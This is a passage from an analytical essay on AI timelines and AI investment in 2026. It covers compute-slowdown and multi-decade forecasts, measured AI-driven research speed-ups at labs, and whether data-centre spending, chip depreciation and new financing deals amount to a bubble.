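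Nesov presented the slowdown as a scenario he could not rule out. It depended mainly on AI failing to become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, and on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers, mostly bringing out abilities the model already had. Both conditions look less likely now. A commenter on the post estimated the market for AI that is only mildly useful to everyone at around $100 billion a year, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed that rate in July 2026. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, which is hard to explain as a skill that earlier models already had.

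Nesov still expects growth in model size to slow. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, he puts the largest practical models at roughly 2 trillion parameters in 2025, 20 trillion in 2026, 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. On this schedule, each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the one before.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker translated a compute slowdown into delays. In their model a lab's compute raises time horizons directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through experiments that lead to better algorithms. In the long run this gives

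growth of time horizon = *c* × growth of compute

where *c* is a constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. For future compute they used OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models then reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown. If returns to compute are diminishing, as the leveling off in their data may indicate, the delays are longer still.

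These forecast dates are already obsolete because they extrapolated a trend in which time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that by early 2026 horizons were growing about tenfold a year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the horizon of Anthropic's Mythos model at around 40 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take two more doublings, or a little over a year even at the old pace. The forecasting model's central claim could still hold, since it concerns how much a slowdown in compute matters, not the starting point.

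### Erdil's case for long timelines

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, expected a much longer wait. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil 2025), he gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, with about a 30% chance of this within ten years. He distrusted extrapolations of how impressive models seem and preferred to extrapolate revenue, which reflects how much useful work the models do.

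Erdil estimated that people around the world earn roughly $20 trillion a year from work that can be done remotely, and he assumed that AI would have automated this work once Nvidia's annual revenue reached that amount. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023, its annualized revenue had grown by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil chose a path in between, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He based this on the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

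A second estimate, based on compute, gave a similar date. Erdil expected AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. In 20 years, if chips keep improving at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. He acknowledged that AI workers have advantages over people, such as being trained once and copied many times, but these had not yet shown up in revenue. AI was earning roughly $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, about as much as the world's output per person, and the figure had not risen since ChatGPT came out.

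Erdil's main disagreement with people who hold short timelines is over the software-only singularity, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress accelerates dramatically without much new hardware. He gave it only about a 10% chance in the next decade, because research also needs compute for experiments and a researcher's job is messier than the coding tasks that models do well. METR researchers were more open to a speed-up. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but thought AI research would likely be substantially automated once horizons reached tens of hours. Todd's estimate for Mythos is in that range.

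Revenue growth since then is evidence against Erdil's view. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were earning at a combined rate of about $30 billion a year, or about $8,500 for each of the 3.55 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates they used. That was still close to his figure. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. They would have needed about four times as much compute as in December to keep revenue per chip the same, and they are unlikely to have added that much in seven months. Capex growth hasn't slowed as spending has increased, either. The four largest spenders' plans imply growth of about 75% for 2026, more than in either of the two previous years.

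A year and a half of fast growth is too short to confirm or refute a 20-year forecast, and $100 billion is only 0.5% of Erdil's threshold. The internet industry also grew quickly for a decade before it slowed.

### How the forecasts did

In October 2026 Todd scored the predictions that he and others had made over the previous 18 months and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% in September. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open math problem on the level of the Millennium Prize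 problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have done so in September 2026, though the result still awaits formal validation.

The missed forecasts are good evidence against the view that progress would have stalled by now, but weaker evidence about long timelines. Most of the misses were on math and coding tests, where answers are easy to check. Forecasters mostly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point, and they were right. Erdil's forecast is about the economy, so revenue is a better test of it than FrontierMath scores.

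Todd thinks many early forecasts, including his own, were too low because they gave too little weight to an acceleration in AI capabilities that began in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds this acceleration in three of four measures, starting around the time reasoning models arrived. Capabilities therefore improved faster while growth in newly added compute was slowing. The faster improvement came partly from developers using compute differently. 80,000 Hours attributes more than two thirds of the reasoning models' gains to longer thinking time, which also uses chips but cannot grow as quickly again.

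### When AI does the research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment and had access to internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI's help with research.

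Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself. In October, the safety report for Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. According to the news site Decrypt, Google attributed the model's better-than-expected score to more compute and organizational investment, which fits the link between spending and progress. A month later, DeepMind's new head credited AI-driven self-improvement for Gemini's recovery, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). A company has reason to play down self-improvement in a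 safety report and to play it up after a successful launch, so a measurement by outsiders would be more reliable than either statement. The labs may also differ in how much AI speeds up their research.

Even at Anthropic, compute still matters when research speeds up. METR (2026) guesses in a July note that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research, because experiments still need chips.

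A version of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model that includes research staff gives a rough idea of how much research AI systems would have to do if compute growth slowed. In it, time horizons grow about 2.4 times a year when compute grows 3.55 times and staff grows 1.6 times, OpenAI's recent rate. If compute growth fell to Nesov's 1.55 times, combined human and AI research labor would have to grow almost ninefold a year to keep time horizons growing at the same pace. The number of AI systems doing research could grow only about as fast as compute, because they run on chips, so research per chip would have to grow nearly sixfold a year.

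That may be possible. Epoch AI, as cited by 80,000 Hours, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. But part of that decline comes from experiments made possible by rapid growth in compute. The model also depends on the assumption that extra labor can always make up for missing compute, which Erdil rejects.

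## Whether the spending was a bubble

Forecasts that rely on fast growth in compute also depend on continued funding. If the boom was a bubble, the money could run out long before chips or electricity do.

People use "bubble" to make at least three claims. One, which matches the term's meaning in finance, is that investors are paying far more for AI shares than future earnings justify. Another is that companies have built more computing capacity than customers will pay to use. A third is that the technology will disappoint.

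Shares can be overpriced, companies can build too much, and AI progress can stall, each without the others. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after the dot-com boom, although its sales kept growing. Telecom companies in the 1990s laid far too much fiber-optic cable, even though the internet became as important as they had hoped. And AI could stop improving while software developers kept the data centers full by using current models.

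The claim about the technology has held up worst. The economist Servaas Storm argued in a working paper that more data and chips cannot fundamentally improve language models beyond a certain point. AI solved hundreds of open math problems in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with his argument. The economic benefits are less clear. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues found that AI's effect on overall productivity still appeared small.

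### The missing revenue

The best-known argument that companies were overbuilding comes from David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. In Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, from June 2024, he estimated how much customers would have to spend on AI to justify a year of investment:

revenue needed = Nvidia's yearly data center sales × 2 × 2

The first doubling covers the other costs of a data center, such as energy, buildings and backup generators. The second allows a 50% gross margin for the businesses that buy the computing and sell AI products. Nvidia's sales were heading for about $150 billion a year, so the AI revenue needed was $600 billion. Cahn generously assumed that Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta would each earn $10 billion a year from AI, added smaller amounts for other companies, and was still $500 billion short. OpenAI had the most AI revenue by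 far, at $3.4 billion.

The $600 billion is what one year's investment has to earn over its lifetime, so comparing it with a single year's revenue exaggerates the gap. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) makes this explicit. By July 2026, one year's investment had to earn $1.5 trillion, and everything built since ChatGPT came out had to earn about $3 trillion in total.

If the equipment lasts five years, its $3 trillion cost comes to $600 billion a year. Frontier labs used something like 40% to 50% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so their share would be $240 billion to $300 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn roughly $115 billion a year. By this rough calculation, lab revenue has to double or triple to pay for the equipment that already exists. It roughly quadrupled in 2026, so growth on that scale is plausible, but every further year of capex raises the revenue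 they need.

In 2024 Cahn expected AI to create enormous economic value but many investors to lose money. He accepted the comparison with railroads, which eventually attracted traffic, but pointed out that a railroad often has a local monopoly, while anyone with enough money can rent out chips. He expected competition to push rental prices down toward the cost of running the chips. That hasn't happened yet. Amazon's cloud business had an operating margin of 39% in the third quarter of 2026.

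Cahn went further in 2025, arguing in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that nothing short of AGI could justify the data centers companies were discussing, which would draw 100 or even 250 gigawatts. He thought progress in new models had slowed and that leading researchers were moving their AGI forecasts later just as investors were betting that it would arrive sooner.

The second half of that argument looks weak after a year of faster progress. Current revenue can't settle the first half, which is about plans for the coming decade. Cahn himself now sees a clearer route to revenue because of AI coding, and writes that people should "stand in awe" of Anthropic's growth.

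### How long chips stay useful

The calculation depends heavily on how long the chips last. If they last three years instead of five, $3 trillion comes to $1 trillion a year rather than $600 billion.

Reported profits also depend on how long the companies assume the hardware will last. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of it on servers and network equipment that it expects to use for six years. Spreading that roughly $33 billion over six years adds $5.6 billion a year in depreciation, while spreading it over three would add $11.1 billion. The investor Michael Burry has argued that three to four years is more realistic than the five to six that most of the companies assume.

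Some evidence supports him. According to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, Amazon shortened its estimate of how long servers last from six years to five in 2025, and AI chips last only one to three years in practice. But Tunguz also cites a 9% yearly failure rate during Meta's training of Llama 3, and at that rate three quarters of the chips would still work after three years.

Old chips are more likely to become uneconomic than to break. Performance per dollar has been improving by about 45% a year, so after four years the same money buys 4.4 times as much computing. Once chips are plentiful, a four-year-old chip could earn less than a quarter of its original rent. This wasn't happening as of July 2026. FactSet found that rental rates and second-hand prices were holding up even for Nvidia's A100 and H100, partly because compute was scarce. Long chip lives therefore depend on strong demand. If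 demand weakens, the companies will have too much capacity and will also have recorded too little depreciation.

### Telecoms and the warnings of 2025

In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to build fiber networks for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they had claimed. Their shares collapsed starting in 2000, several went bankrupt, and much of the fiber lay unused for years.

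The AI build-out is already larger relative to the economy than the telecom boom was at its height. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts US spending on data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that planned projects would take an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would also exceed the canal, railroad, electrification and highway booms.

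AI spending looks safer than the telecom boom in one major way and riskier in another. The largest AI spenders have very profitable older businesses, which most of the failed telecom companies lacked. But fiber laid in 1999 was still useful in 2015, and AI chips are not expected to last that long.

Official warnings in 2025 were mostly about share prices. That October, the Bank of England said the valuations of AI companies looked stretched and the risk of a sharp correction had grown. The head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) compared valuations with those of the internet boom. The IMF's chief economist thought a crash would be less likely than most to spread to the banks, because companies were not borrowing to pay for the investment. The point about borrowing was roughly true of 2024, when new debt equaled 9% of the hyperscalers' capex, but by mid-2026 the figure had risen to 32%.

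### When capex overtook cash flow

Epoch AI anticipated this shift in a June 2026 analysis of the five hyperscalers. It fitted exponential trends to their operating cash flow and cash capex from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew 23% a year and capex 70%, so capex as a share of cash flow grew by a factor of

1.70 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.38

a year. At that rate the share goes from half to all in a little over two years. The lines cross around the third quarter of 2026, when the companies' combined free cash flow reaches zero. Starting the cash flow trend earlier moves the date by a quarter or so either way.

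The dates differ widely by company. Oracle had already crossed by June. For the other four, the third-quarter results allow a first test:

| Company | Crossover on trend | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | about mid-2026 | negative |
| Alphabet | Q1 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Q3 2027 | negative |
| Microsoft | Q3 2028 | positive |

Epoch AI roughly predicted the order in which the companies' free cash flow would turn negative, but Alphabet's and Meta's did so sooner than their trends implied. A single quarter can be unrepresentative, and Alphabet's included a European fine and the cost of stocking up on TPU systems that it plans to sell.

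The four companies in the table still had a combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion over the twelve months through the third quarter of 2026, according to Platformonomics, down 70% from a year earlier. The twelve-month total had been $88 billion higher one quarter before. If the third quarter of 2025, which dropped out of the total, was average for that year, the four companies' combined free cash flow was about negative $36 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Including Oracle would probably make it more negative, so the crossover seems to have come when Epoch AI projected it.

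The companies can spend more cash than they bring in and still be profitable. Suppose a company has $100 billion of operating cash flow and spends $150 billion on servers that it expects to use for six years. It is $50 billion short of cash, but only $25 billion of the servers' cost counts against that year's profit. Amazon (2026) reported a record operating margin of 13.9% for the third quarter. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) gives its free cash flow over the previous twelve months as −$42.4 billion.

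A company that cut its capex would have cash again within a quarter or two, but depreciation on earlier purchases would reduce its profits for years. Cutting is also harder than it looks from the cash figures, because companies have already committed to future purchases. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of these commitments at the end of September.

### Who lends the money

The hyperscalers can borrow easily. FactSet reports that four of the five have total debt of at most about one year's earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. Oracle owes much more relative to its earnings, and in July S&P cut its credit rating to one step above junk. Alphabet also sold shares through an $84.75 billion program. The five companies have signed about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that do not yet count as debts on their balance sheets.

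It is less clear whether younger AI companies can borrow on this scale. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a $34.5 billion loan that pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs for Anthropic. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, alongside Blackstone and several global banks. The money goes to a company created for the deal, which buys the chips in about 16 stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders.

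Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, guarantees most of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and it then covers what the protected lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The lenders fall into three groups:

| Group | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | yes |
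| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

The investors in group B are willing to lend against Anthropic's promise to pay and the resale value of the chips, but they want 2.75 percentage points more interest than group A2. On $24 billion, that comes to $660 million a year. Broadcom's guarantee is worth at most that much, because some of the difference reflects group A2 being repaid before group B.

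Separate companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centers for Anthropic, with Google partly guaranteeing the rent. In all, investors lent nearly $50 billion for a program that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the near-term limit on the labs' compute.

Van Nieuwerburgh objects that such structures move risk around without removing it. They allow more borrowing against each data center, they hide obligations that only come due in a crisis, and the payments all depend on a few tenants. The guarantees make this worse in one respect, because Anthropic would be most likely to stop paying if demand for AI fell. Broadcom would then owe up to $29 billion just as its own chip sales were shrinking and used chips were losing value.

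The guarantees may also be hard to scale. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, that would take nearly $700 billion of debt. Guarantees in the same proportion would come to almost $600 billion, more than one supplier could credibly promise. Epoch AI is probably right about the next year or two, but its conclusion holds for later years only if lenders accept much more risk without a guarantee.

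### Evidence of demand

Customers were using the new capacity about as fast as companies could install it. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud sales grew 39%, its fastest growth in nearly five years. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48%. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

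Some of this demand comes from the labs themselves, which pay partly with investors' money. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, compared with Amazon's total cloud sales of $46 billion. Revenue from the labs' own customers is therefore better evidence. Anthropic's revenue grew from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and Todd put it at about $65 billion in September. OpenAI's revenue passed $25 billion in February and reached $50 billion by the end of September, but at the end of November it was no higher and nearly 20% below the company's target.

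Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, the world's Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model, and compared that with potential demand. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests but only 500 million for the very long ones common in coding. Potential demand was between 200 million and 4 billion a second. If all requests were short, even the high estimate of demand would leave most of the capacity unused. But demand was growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, and at those rates demand would catch up in about a year and a half. If requests were as long as those common in coding, demand could already exceed capacity.

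Epoch AI acknowledges that these estimates are rough. Token counts don't distinguish small models from large ones, and they include free uses such as the AI summaries in Google Search. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the analyst Evans doubts that the shortage will last. He attributes the shortage in the first half of 2026 to a single use, software development, and expects a trillion dollars or more of new data centers to relieve it. He thinks AI models may become a low-margin commodity, in which case data center owners could earn poor returns even if their data centers were full.

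On balance, the evidence from 2026 suggests that companies have not overbuilt so far. It is much less informative about 2028, when many of the data centers now under construction will open.

### The fall in AI shares

Share prices still fell sharply. Alphabet lost almost 13% in a day at the end of October, partly because growth in its search business had slowed. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, which left it 11.9% below its October record. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell 9.3% and its rival AMD 17.3%. Investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and limits on data center construction after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections.

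AI stocks sold off again on December 4, after news that OpenAI's revenue was flat. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that Nvidia fell 7.8%, though the company was also late with its quarterly accounts and under scrutiny over chips that may have reached China. Anthropic's shares hit a record the same day, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. This suggests investors thought OpenAI's trouble came at least partly from losing business to a competitor.

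The Nasdaq closed that day about 12% below its record, only slightly lower than a month earlier. After the dot-com boom, it lost more than three quarters of its value. Rising interest rates also hurt shares in companies whose profits lie far in the future. The decline so far is some evidence that AI shares were too expensive, but very little evidence that the data centers will go unused.

A deeper fall might do less damage to the economy than many people expect. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the build-out had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. His estimate rose to 0.6% when he included the stock market boom, which encourages people to spend. If both reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point in the second, well short of a recession.

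*Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported an earlier estimate by Furman that sounds far more dramatic. It subtracted investment in data centers and information technology from growth but did not account for what would have happened without that investment, such as lower imports and lower interest rates. The newer estimate is a better guide to the effects of a crash, but it comes from a single model, and Furman cautions against treating it as definitive. The damage could be larger if, for example, private lenders suffered losses.

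### What a crash would do to AI progress

People who work on AI safety have discussed a crash both as a cause of slower progress and as evidence about how close very capable AI is.

A crash would affect AI progress mainly by shrinking budgets. Labs that depend on outside money would have to cut research and postpone larger training runs. Safety research would probably suffer too, because the labs, and donors who made their fortunes in technology, pay for much of it. Google and Microsoft could keep funding AI research with profits from their other businesses, so a crash might concentrate frontier research in fewer companies.

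A crash would also leave cheap compute behind. Cahn made this point in 2023 in *AI's $200B Question*, calling overbuilding good in the long term but potentially messy in the short term. Startups and surviving labs could rent chips for less, because prices would no longer have to cover what the first owners paid. The benefit would fade within a few years as the chips aged, whereas cheap fiber helped internet companies for more than a decade.

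Whether a crash should change AI timelines depends on its cause. If customers stopped paying for better models, that would be good evidence that the models were less useful than they seemed. A crash that began with interest rates or a failed lender would be little evidence about the technology, though it could still delay it. Anyone who would lengthen their timelines because of a crash should also have shortened them during the boom.

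Most of the worries behind the sell-off in November and December were about money, politics and competition, so the fall in prices is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do. Some of those worries could still slow progress directly. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on November 5. UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the US data center capacity expected to open in 2028.
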